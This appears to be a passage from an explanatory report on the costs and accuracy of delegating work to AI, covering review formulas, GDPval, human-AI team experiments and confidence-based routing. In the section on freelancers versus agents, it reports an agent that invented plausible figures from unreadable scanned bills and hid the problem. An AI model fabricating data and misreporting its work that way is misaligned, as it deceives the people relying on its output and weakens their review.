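AI-executed work with review therefore lets the most errors through in this example, but it saves a lot of time. Leaving out the losses from errors, a profile costs $400 in human-only work, $305 with assistance and $139 with execution and review. With the losses included, the expected costs are:

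- Human-only: $400 + 0.04L
- AI-assisted: $305 + 0.03L
- AI-executed with review: $139 + 0.0509L

Review saves $166 per profile compared with assistance but adds 0.0209 errors. It therefore has the lower expected cost only if *L* is below $166 / 0.0209, or about $7,900.

| Loss from an escaped error | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-executed with review | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $440 | $335 | $190 | $155 |
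| $5,000 | $600 | $455 | $394 | $755 |
| $20,000 | $1,200 | $905 | $1,157 | $3,005 |

For losses up to about $1,350, not checking at all is cheapest, because review and rework cost more than the errors they prevent. This option is only available if nothing requires a human decision. The comparisons below exclude it unless otherwise noted.

Human-only work is never the cheapest mode in this example because the example assumes that assistance makes people both faster and more accurate. But assistance can also make people less accurate, for instance if they adopt wrong suggestions. If it raises their error rate to 5%, review is cheapest up to a loss of about $24,000, and human-only work is cheapest above that. Assistance is then never the cheapest mode. It costs less than human-only work for losses up to $9,500, but review costs even less for those losses.

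The detection rate matters just as much. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors, AI-executed work with review is cheaper than human-only work only up to a loss of about $5,200, compared with $24,000 before. It is cheaper than AI-assisted work with the original 3% error rate only up to about $2,900, down from $7,900. Up to about $2,100, skipping the review would be cheaper still. AI-executed work with a weak review is therefore the cheapest option only for losses between about $2,100 and $2,900.

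Review can be the best choice even when a lot is at stake, provided the detection rate is high. As *L* grows, wages matter less, and the mode that lets the fewest errors through becomes the cheapest. In the example, once the reviewer catches about 85% of the AI's errors, review lets through fewer errors than assistance and is cheaper however large the loss. A firm should therefore measure *d* before it relies on review for important work.

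Faster checking helps only modestly. If good tests cut the review from 45 minutes to six but catch the same share of errors, the limit against assistance rises from $7,900 to about $11,000. But if the review takes three hours, as it might for a judgement about a body of research, AI-executed work costs more than assistance at every value of *L*.

The formula also assumes that people redo rejected work from scratch, but often the reviewer can just correct a number or rewrite a paragraph. If she can repair a rejected profile in one hour, the limit against assistance is about $10,000.

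### OpenAI's estimates for professional work

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI made a similar calculation for tasks from real jobs. Its benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, which includes producing spreadsheets, slides, legal documents and engineering drawings. For 220 of the tasks, other experts from the same occupation compared the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which one the AI had produced. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

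Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an expert let the AI try first, reviewed the result, and did the task herself if it wasn't good enough. The expected time for a task is:

M + R + (1 − v)H

*M* is the time the AI takes, *R* is the expert's review time, and *H* is the time she needs to do the task herself. The win rate, *v*, is the share of comparisons in which the experts preferred the AI's result. The experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to do a task. Other experts checked these reports, but the true figure could be higher or lower. The study's software recorded an average review time of 109 minutes. At median wages, doing a task costs $361 and reviewing a result costs $86. In a second version, the expert has the AI try again after every failure. The table shows the speed and cost improvement over an expert working alone, so a value below 1 means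 that using the AI was slower or more expensive.

| AI model | Win rate | Speed, one attempt | Cost, one attempt | Speed, repeated attempts | Cost, repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.90× | 0.46× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.13× | 1.28× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.18× | 1.39× | 1.63× |

GPT-5 produced its results about 90 times faster than the experts, but nearly all of that advantage disappears once an expert has to review every result and redo the failures. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been quicker working alone. Trying the model once saves time only if its win rate is higher than the time to review divided by the time to do the task, here 109 / 404, or about 27%.

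The same ratio limits how much time a better AI can save. Even if the expert never had to redo anything, she would still spend 109 minutes on review, so she could work at most 3.7 times as fast as before. To save more, she would have to review faster or not review every result.

GDPval's formula resembles the one for AI-executed work with review, but it omits the loss from escaped errors. It also assumes that the expert can recognise a good result. The graders in the study agreed only 71% of the time, so real reviewers would presumably accept some bad results and reject some good ones. The graders could also compare the AI's result with a human expert's, which reviewers normally can't do. This may have made grading easier, although reading two results takes longer than reading one.

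Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't count the time people spend reviewing human work, or the possibility that the human's result is bad too. Both omissions make the AI look worse. So does the assumption that repeated attempts are no better than the first, because an expert can improve her instruction after seeing what went wrong. They also acknowledge leaving out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which makes the AI look better.

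That cost could easily outweigh the savings. In GDPval, other experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's failures as catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 failed in at most 61% of comparisons, catastrophic failures make up at most 1.8% of its results. Suppose the reviewer misses one in ten of these, and each one missed costs $100,000. The expected loss is then up to about $180 per task, while one attempt with GPT-5 saved about $55. Human experts also make catastrophic mistakes, so only the extra loss from using GPT-5 should count, but GDPval provides no comparable rate for humans.

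The same ratings suggest that the formula sends too much work back to the expert. Only about 29% of GPT-5's failures were bad or catastrophic. Most of the others were usable but weaker than the human version, and in 23% of the ratings the second expert preferred the AI's result. An employer who only needs usable work would have rejected at most about 18% of the results, and the process would have been roughly twice as fast as an expert working alone. The estimated time savings therefore depend heavily on whether the reviewer demands the best available work or accepts work that is good enough.

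The tasks are easier to delegate than much office work. Epoch AI describes them as well-specified, the instructions contain all the context the AI needs, and the tasks involve no conversations with colleagues or clients. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

Scores have since risen considerably. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, GPT-5.5 matched or beat the human expert in 84.9% of comparisons, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 67.3%. If ties count as successes and everything else stays as it was for GPT-5, a score of 84.9% would make the expert about 2.3 times as fast, and review would take more than 60% of the remaining time. The results tables on the launch page for OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra, don't include GDPval.

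Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, but its scores don't fit into the formula because they show which AI does best on such tasks, not how often an expert would have to redo its work. The scores are Elo ratings, which come from chess and rank players by their results against each other. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies a panel of judges that compares the models' results in pairs. In a November 2026 version of the ranking on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, and models from Meta and Moonshot AI's Kimi series were close behind.

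A newer AI isn't always better at this work either. On an earlier version of the same benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with Sol's 45, so it may have done less work on each one. A firm that switches to a new AI should measure *p* again, even if the new one does better on most benchmarks.

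### Where the estimates can go wrong

The formulas treat errors as independent, but they are often correlated. A company that reports its emissions in a confusing way may confuse the AI, the reviewer and the person who redoes the profile. The reviewer then catches fewer errors than usual, and the redone profile is more likely to be wrong. If people got 15% of the redone profiles wrong instead of 4%, the limit below which review beats assistance would fall from $7,900 to about $4,500.

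Errors can also repeat across tasks. Suppose the instruction doesn't specify which of the two Scope 2 methods to use, and the AI picks the wrong one for all 200 companies. One or even two reviewers working from the same instruction may not notice. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding more automated reviewers provides no new evidence that the requirements are right if they all rely on the same requirements and context. The average cost per profile may look acceptable, but the fund would have 200 wrong profiles at the same time.

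Expected cost can also mislead when a disaster is rare but severe. It treats a 1% chance of losing $1 million like a certain loss of $10,000, although a small fund might survive losing $10,000 but not $1 million. The analyst is also unlikely to see such a disaster in a sample of 50 profiles, so her estimate of *L* will probably leave it out. Considering the worst plausible outcome separately is safer. If the fund couldn't afford it, the analyst can pick the mode that makes it least likely, even at a higher expected cost, or add a step that lets someone undo the damage.

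Finally, she may not know *p* well enough to choose. She can start by calculating the value of *p* at which her decision would change. In the example with a loss of $5,000, review is cheaper than assistance if *p* is below about 18%. Suppose she tests the AI on 40 profiles and finds six wrong. Her best estimate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 29%, so review could cost from $240 to $660 per profile, compared with $455 for assistance. If she tests 200 profiles and finds 30 wrong, the interval narrows to between 11% and 21%. This still includes 18%, so she can't be sure that review is cheaper. But review would cost only about $50 more per profile than assistance at 21%, and about $140 less at 11%, so she can reasonably choose review and keep counting errors.

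## What experiments show about working alone, with AI, and handing the task over

The worked example assumed that AI assistance saves the analyst an hour per profile and makes her more accurate. Researchers have tested assumptions like these in hundreds of experiments. On average, people working with AI do better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The evidence on speed is weaker, partly because people are bad at estimating how much time AI saves them.

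### Better than the person, or better than both

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each measured how well people did a task alone, how well an AI did it alone, and how well the two did it together. Many experiments tested several arrangements, so the analysis covers 370 comparisons.

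Some experiments measured accuracy and others measured text quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every difference into Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual scores vary), with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

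On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

In one experiment, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time when they saw an AI's prediction, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The AI helped people a lot, but someone who only wanted correct answers would have done best to use its predictions unchanged.

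The right comparison depends on which modes are available. If Article 22 requires a human decision, the AI can't decide alone, so the question is whether people decide better with it than without it. If the AI may decide alone, the relevant comparison is between the 69% that people scored with its help and the 73% it scored by itself, and the people also cost more.

These experiments only partly match the three modes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. When the options are fixed, the AI's suggestion is already a complete answer, so someone who reads "fake" and decides whether to agree is doing something between AI-assisted work and review. The averages are therefore weak evidence of how well an analyst would review a finished spreadsheet.

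### Where people add something

When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI alone did better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54).

A counterpart to the hotel-review experiment used bird pictures but kept the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
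|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. Those would be the highest accuracies people could reach by choosing between their own answer and the AI's. They came fairly close with the birds, but too often chose the wrong answer with the hotel reviews.

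Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. This seems plausible, since a birdwatcher can see that the AI has confused two species, while few people can reliably tell a fake review from a real one.

The type of task mattered as well. People with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone on decisions (*g* = −0.27), but slightly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (*g* = 0.19). The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and wasn't statistically significant, although the difference between the two types of task was. Explanations and confidence scores from the AI, which many designers hope will help people decide when to trust it, made no significant difference.

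An AI's reliability can also differ between tasks that look alike. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023) compared Boston Consulting Group consultants working with and without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked faster and produced better results on a set of product-development tasks. On a business case that seemed about as hard, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and today's models might well solve the case, but the analyst still can't infer the AI's error rate on one subtask from its error rate on a similar one. An AI that reliably copies emissions figures may be unreliable at deciding whether a merger makes two years' figures incomparable.

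### Newer studies with generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were older AI tools that made predictions, and all of them predate current language models. The results may already have been changing. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that in studies from 2022 and 2023, the analysis showed no overall gain or loss from combining humans and AI, compared with the better of the two working alone.

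Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, also found losses in a newer and much larger analysis, which covered only generative AI and included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result is less certain than the size of the analysis suggests, because only 54 experiments measured how the AI did alone. Leaving out eight outliers shrank the loss to −0.20.

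AI helped people more when it was the stronger of the two, and when people and AI handled different parts of the task. Dividing the task was also associated with better results compared with whichever did better alone. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had tried a fixed division, too few to tell whether it helped. This time, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. But the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and experiments that divide the task may differ from the others in other ways. The researchers treat these findings as ideas for further experiments.

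*AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of delegated work. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each step, and a different company's AI checked another 30. The second AI disagreed with 10% of the decisions on abstracts and 17% of those on full papers, but found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. As with the analyst's test of 30 results, finding no errors in such a small sample is only weak evidence that the rest are correct.

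### Physicians answering the same questions

An average over hundreds of experiments can't show what happens when a person and an AI disagree. A recent experiment with physicians can.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw the answer from an AI system called CORA and could change their own. CORA searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. It ran on Llama 4 Scout, a model much weaker than the strongest available.

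Physicians got 70.8% of the answers right alone and 82.6% after seeing CORA's answers. CORA alone scored 87.5%, calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. We can also use those counts to break down all 736 decisions by whether the physician, CORA, both or neither was right at the start.

| Before the physician saw CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right in the end |
|---|---|---|
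| Both right | 473 | 467 |
| Only CORA right | 171 | 110 |
| Only the physician right | 48 | 31 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 |

A physician who always copied CORA would have scored 87.5%. Using their own judgement, the physicians answered correctly in 31 cases where CORA was wrong, but incorrectly in 67 cases where CORA was right. In 61 of those 67, they kept a wrong answer or switched to another wrong one, and in the other six they changed a correct answer that matched CORA's. If they had always judged correctly when to follow CORA, they would have scored 94%.

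The citations both helped and misled physicians. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians gave up their correct answer in 15 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported CORA, and in 2 of the 25 where they saw no support.

The physicians always answered alone first, so some of the improvement may come from thinking about each question twice. The questions were also exam-style, with every option listed and no patient needing further tests.

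The size of the gain varies between trials. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. Access to GPT-4 barely helped the physicians, even though it scored 92% alone. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial of 92 physicians deciding how to manage patients' care, in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

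*A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* used chat logs from two trials to test whether the gap arose because physicians left out important details when they typed a case into the chatbot. Physicians who pasted in the whole case did no better than those who summarised it or asked short questions. The gap probably has more to do with how physicians used the answers than with missing details.

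A more structured process may help. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) randomised 70 clinicians to use conventional resources or a system built for collaboration. In that system, the clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first, 82% when it gave its opinion second and 75% with conventional resources. The scores for the two orders didn't differ significantly from each other or from the AI's alone. Unlike those in the trial by Goh and colleagues, clinicians using this system therefore didn't fall far below the AI's accuracy, but they didn't clearly improve on it either.

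*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial at 16 Kenyan clinics that, unlike those above, measured whether patients got better. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had a language model and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. After adjustment, the result slightly favoured the model, but it wasn't statistically significant, even with more than 9,000 patients. Most patients in both groups did well, so better decisions could change the outcome for only a few.

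### Delegating a step or the whole task

Multiple-choice questions take little time to review, so they can't show what happens when an AI produces a large piece of work. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) hired three freelancers for each of 16 longer tasks, such as analysing data, writing reports and designing a company's web page. They recorded the freelancers' screens and let them use any tools.

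About a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI. Most of the freelancers who used it did so for a single step, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, and otherwise worked as usual. They finished 24.3% faster than people who didn't use AI. The others, who had an AI do the whole task and then worked on the result, took 17.7% longer than people without AI.

The freelancers who delegated everything spent less time building and more time reading the instructions they exchanged with the AI, checking its output and fixing its programs. To fix an error in the AI's draft, a person first has to understand work they didn't do. The GDPval estimates for GPT-4o were consistent with this.

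But the sample is tiny. A quarter of the 48 recordings is 12, and Wang and colleagues classed 75% of those as help with a step, so about nine were of that kind and three were full delegation. The freelancers also chose how to use AI. Wang and colleagues suspect that those with less expertise were more likely to delegate the whole task, and less expert freelancers would probably have been slower anyway. The 17.7% slowdown is an example of how delegation can fail, but a poor estimate of how much it usually slows work.

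Wang and colleagues also gave the tasks to AI agents with no human involvement. On tasks that both agents and people completed successfully, the agents took 88.3% less time. An open-source agent cost $0.94 or $2.39 per task, depending on the model, while a freelancer charged an average of $24.79. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's. One agent couldn't read the numbers in scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. A reviewer who checked only whether the spreadsheet was complete and tidy would have accepted it.

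In one demonstration, an agent failed at a data analysis because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent completed the analysis correctly, 68.7% faster than a person working alone. The agents in the study ran on models from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably find the files themselves, but a person can still do whichever step the AI fails on.

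### How much faster people feel, and how much faster they are

A trial with programmers suggests that if the analyst asks her colleagues how much time AI saves them, their answers could be badly wrong.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects, who had worked on them for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, so the trial compared human-only work with a free choice of whether to use AI. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

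Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time for a task by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. Tasks with AI actually took 19% longer. Forecasts from economists and AI experts were even further off, at 39% and 38% less time.

The developers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times, with and without AI, but the developers were wrong about the difference AI made.

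Screen recordings give some idea of where the time went. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, and 4% waiting for it. Some said the work took less effort with AI, which may be why it felt faster.

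Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming. The developers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects had strict standards and many unwritten conventions that the AI had no information about. A newcomer to a small project might well save time with AI. Similarly, an AI could save the emissions analyst more time on an industry she has never covered than on one she has followed for years.

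The AI tools have also improved a lot since early 2025. METR, the AI evaluation organisation where Becker and Rush work, started a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new ones (METR, 2026). But the confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither group shows a clear effect.

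A larger problem is that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours alone. AI saves the most time on such tasks, so leaving them out makes the study underestimate its benefit. The lower pay, $50 an hour compared with $150 in the first trial, probably made this worse. METR thinks that AI did speed up developers by early 2026, but considers its data only very weak evidence of how much.

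*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent analysis, tried to account for the missing developers and tasks. Under assumptions chosen to favour AI, the overall time saving rose from 6% to 20%. The first trial may have had the same problem to a lesser degree. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

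AI agents have made working time harder to measure. Developers in the second experiment often worked on something else while an agent was running, so a task could take three hours from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's time. The cost formulas should use the time a person spends on the task, including the time needed to get back into it after an interruption.

She can run a small version of the trial herself. She lists her next 40 profiles, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and records her time. She has to fix the list before the first toss and finish every profile on it. Otherwise she may drop the tedious ones she was assigned to do alone.

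### What people add as AI gets better

The experiments support using AI to help people with decisions they have to make anyway. They give much less support for having a person reconsider every decision made by an AI that is better at the task. There is little evidence on AI-executed work with review, and none of the experiments above measured time, errors and review for all three modes. The analyst therefore needs her own measurements to choose between assistance and review.

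The physicians' results can show how a better AI changes the value of a person's judgement. Suppose a person turns a share *r* of the AI's wrong results into right ones, and a share *s* of its right results into wrong ones. With *p* as the AI error rate, the person raises accuracy only if:

p × r > (1 − p) × s

CORA was wrong in 92 decisions, and the physicians rescued 31 of them, so *r* was about 34%. It was right in 644, and they spoiled 67 of those, so *s* was about 10%. With these values, the physicians would have improved on CORA only if its error rate had been above about 24%, but it was 12.5%.

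A stronger AI makes the condition harder to meet, because reviewers have fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA on GPT-5, it answered 93.0% of a larger set of questions correctly. If physicians treated its answers as they treated the weaker version's, about 86% of their final answers would be correct. To improve on an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, they could spoil no more than 1.8% of its correct answers.

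Both shares would probably change in practice. People may trust a stronger AI more and change fewer of its correct answers to wrong ones. But its remaining errors may be harder to recognise, so people may correct fewer of them.

Review looks much more effective in the profile example from the previous section. The reviewer catches 70% of the errors, and whoever redoes a rejected profile usually gets it right, so review corrects about 67% of the wrong profiles (*r*). Correct profiles that she rejects by mistake also usually come back right, so review makes only 0.2% of the correct profiles wrong (*s*). At those rates, review raises accuracy if the AI is wrong more than about 0.3% of the time. The figures are invented, but they reflect a real difference, because the reviewer can check profiles against the company's report, while the physicians often had only their own knowledge.

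Accuracy also counts all errors equally. If each of the 31 errors the physicians corrected would have done more than about 2.2 times as much harm as each of the 67 they introduced, their involvement would have reduced total harm despite the lower score. This could happen if physicians were especially good at noticing dangerous mistakes, but the published counts don't separate those from harmless ones.

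People are still useful even at tasks where AI outperforms them. NPR's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) quotes researchers who tested a model on diagnosing patients and said the results don't support replacing doctors. One of them, Rodman, thought the model would probably have done worse on the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. People can also get information that the AI hasn't been given. The analyst may read a table no more accurately than the AI, but she can phone the company and ask which Scope 2 method it used.

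## Deciding case by case which work goes to the AI and which to a person

An AI that beats people on average can still do worse than them on some cases. When many similar cases arrive, the analyst can let the AI decide the ones it handles well and decide the rest herself, rather than pick one mode for the whole batch. This is usually called routing.

To decide which cases go to the AI and which to a person, an analyst needs a signal that is available before anyone knows the right answers. The AI's own confidence can serve if it is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often its answers turn out to be right. When a calibrated AI gives its answers an 80% chance of being right, about 80% of them are. If only 60% were, the analyst would leave too many cases to the AI.

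### When the person should decide

Suppose 1,000 companies report a Scope 2 figure without saying clearly which method they used. The analyst wants to know whether each figure is market-based, and an AI gives her a probability *x* that it is. If she automates the decision, she takes "yes" when *x* is above 0.5 and "no" when it is below, and the answer is right with probability max{*x*, 1 − *x*}. For example, a "yes" at *x* = 0.95 is right 95% of the time, and a "no" at *x* = 0.10 is right 90% of the time.

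She could instead tell a colleague the probability and let him decide. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky write V(*x*) for the accuracy of a person who knows that the AI gives probability *x*. If only accuracy matters, it is best to automate a case when max{*x*, 1 − *x*} exceeds V(*x*) and to leave it to the person otherwise. The table applies this rule to two invented cases.

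| AI's probability | AI alone is right | Person who knows it is right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 90% | The AI |
| 0.60 | 60% | 72% | The person |

If the AI's confidence is 0.95 on each of 100 figures, it gets 5 wrong and the person gets 10 wrong, so the AI's answers should be used without sending the figures to the person. If its confidence is 0.60, the AI gets 40 wrong and the person gets 28 wrong, so the person should decide.

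Someone who hears "95%" from the AI but is right only 90% of the time must be overruling it too often, since he could do better by copying it. If he weighed the AI's probability and his own evidence perfectly, he would never do worse than the AI, and accuracy would then be no reason to automate anything.

A firm can measure V(*x*) by showing people the AI's probabilities on cases with known answers and recording how often the people are right at each probability. Agarwal and colleagues use the resulting curve to predict how well other arrangements would work, such as hiding the AI's probability or rounding it, without testing each one. These predictions are valid only if people's accuracy depends solely on the probability they see. Someone who sees "70%" must do equally well whether the AI's probability is 70% for every case, or 50% for half the cases and 90% for the other half.

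The rule leaves out the cost of the person's time. At *x* = 0.60, the colleague prevents 12 errors per 100 figures. If each decision takes him three minutes at $100 an hour, the 100 decisions cost $500, which is worth paying only if preventing an error saves more than about $42.

### A test with fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues tried the method in an online experiment in which US participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, while participants could search the web. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and their chance of winning another $20 rose with their accuracy.

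In the first stage, in July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw GPT-4o's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o alone (73.3%). But they did much better than GPT-4o where it was unsure. When its probability was 0.5, equivalent to a guess, participants were right 62% of the time. They did worse than GPT-4o when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69.

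The researchers used these results to design five policies and predict their accuracy. In September 2024 they tested the policies on 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under each policy.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | No probability for the statement | 74.8% | 74.7% |
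| People | The AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People | One of three rounded probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People | No probability for the statement | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. The largest error was for people working without the AI's probabilities, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements that were easy for GPT-4o were also somewhat easier for people, which their assumption about V(*x*) doesn't allow for.

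When people had to decide every case, seeing the AI's probabilities raised their accuracy by more than three points. The probabilities carry little information when the AI is unsure, so once it had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its probabilities for the rest added only 0.2 points, which wasn't statistically significant.

The analyst could therefore handle the uncertain figures without looking at the AI's answers and lose almost nothing. Her part would then be human-only work, and because her answers would be independent of the AI's, she could also use them to measure its errors.

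Routing also saved time. People who decided every statement themselves while seeing the AI's probabilities averaged 45 seconds per statement. With routing, the average fell to 20 seconds when people saw the AI's probability on the statements left to them and 16 seconds when they didn't, counting automated statements as zero seconds.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the participants' shortfall on confident cases to overconfidence in their own information. They calculate that exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it would raise accuracy from the 73.5% predicted with unexaggerated numbers to 74.7% if people took the exaggerated numbers at face value, but would lower it slightly, to 73.3%, once people had learned to discount them.

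The participants were amateurs judging politically neutral statements, so the cut-offs and the size of the gains probably won't carry over directly to an investment fund. Experienced analysts may beat the AI on more cases than the amateurs did, or be slower to accept its advice. The fund would need to measure V(*x*) with its own staff.

### What changes with a stronger AI

The 2026 version of the paper also estimates what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. Agarwal and colleagues collected Sol's probabilities for 5,000 of the statements and combined them with the V(*x*) they had measured in 2024, without running a new experiment with people.

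| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see its probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with the best routing | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Routing raises accuracy over full automation by 2.3 points with GPT-4o and by 0.4 points with Sol (both before rounding). With Sol, people still get about one statement in seven, but mostly statements near the cut-offs, where they are hardly more accurate than the AI. Per 1,000 statements, they would make 139 decisions to prevent about four errors. That is about 35 decisions per error, or 26 minutes at 45 seconds per decision.

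If people had to decide everything, the result would now be 3.4 points worse than Sol's own. The previous section's estimate for physicians with a stronger AI followed the same pattern.

These estimates assume that people would respond to Sol's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Agarwal and colleagues also checked 20 statements on which Sol disagreed with the reference answer, and found that the reference was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol's true accuracy is therefore probably above 86.4%. Faulty reference answers also pull calibrated probabilities towards the middle, so a firm that relies on those probabilities may send cases to people when the AI could have decided them.

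How a firm obtains the probability also matters. The researchers computed a score for each statement from the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. They grouped the scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. When they instead asked GPT-4o to state a probability, its accuracy was 67.5%, barely better than calling every statement true. Newer reasoning models don't readily provide next-word probabilities, so users usually have to rely on stated ones, which are often rounded.

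### Before leaving confident cases unreviewed

Under the most accurate policy in the experiment, no one reviews the cases where the AI is confident. GPT-4o decided alone whenever it put the probability that a statement was true above 0.69, so about three in ten of the statements it rated at 0.70 were false. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about 15% of its automated decisions were wrong. People would have made even more errors on the same statements, but a firm may still be unwilling to let the AI's errors through unreviewed.

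The rule also makes assumptions that often don't hold in office work. An AI that is well calibrated on average can become poorly calibrated when the mix of cases changes. For example, it may be right about 90% of the figures to which it gives a 90% probability only because its overconfidence about insurers offsets its underconfidence about steel makers. If the fund then adds 300 insurers, the AI will make more errors than its probabilities suggest.

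The basic version covers only yes-or-no answers. Agarwal and colleagues extend it to a fixed list of options, but an emissions profile isn't chosen from such a list. The analyst could turn the profile into a yes-or-no question by asking how likely the profile is to contain an error that matters. She would have to calibrate this probability on profiles she has already checked.

Counting correct answers also treats every error as equally bad. Suppose it costs the fund $1,000 to treat a figure as market-based when it isn't, and $10 to exclude one that is. At *x* = 0.95, the expected loss is $50 for answering "yes" and $9.50 for answering "no", so "no" is the safer automatic answer even though it is wrong 95% of the time. The method can handle unequal losses if the firm measures people's average loss at each probability instead of their accuracy.

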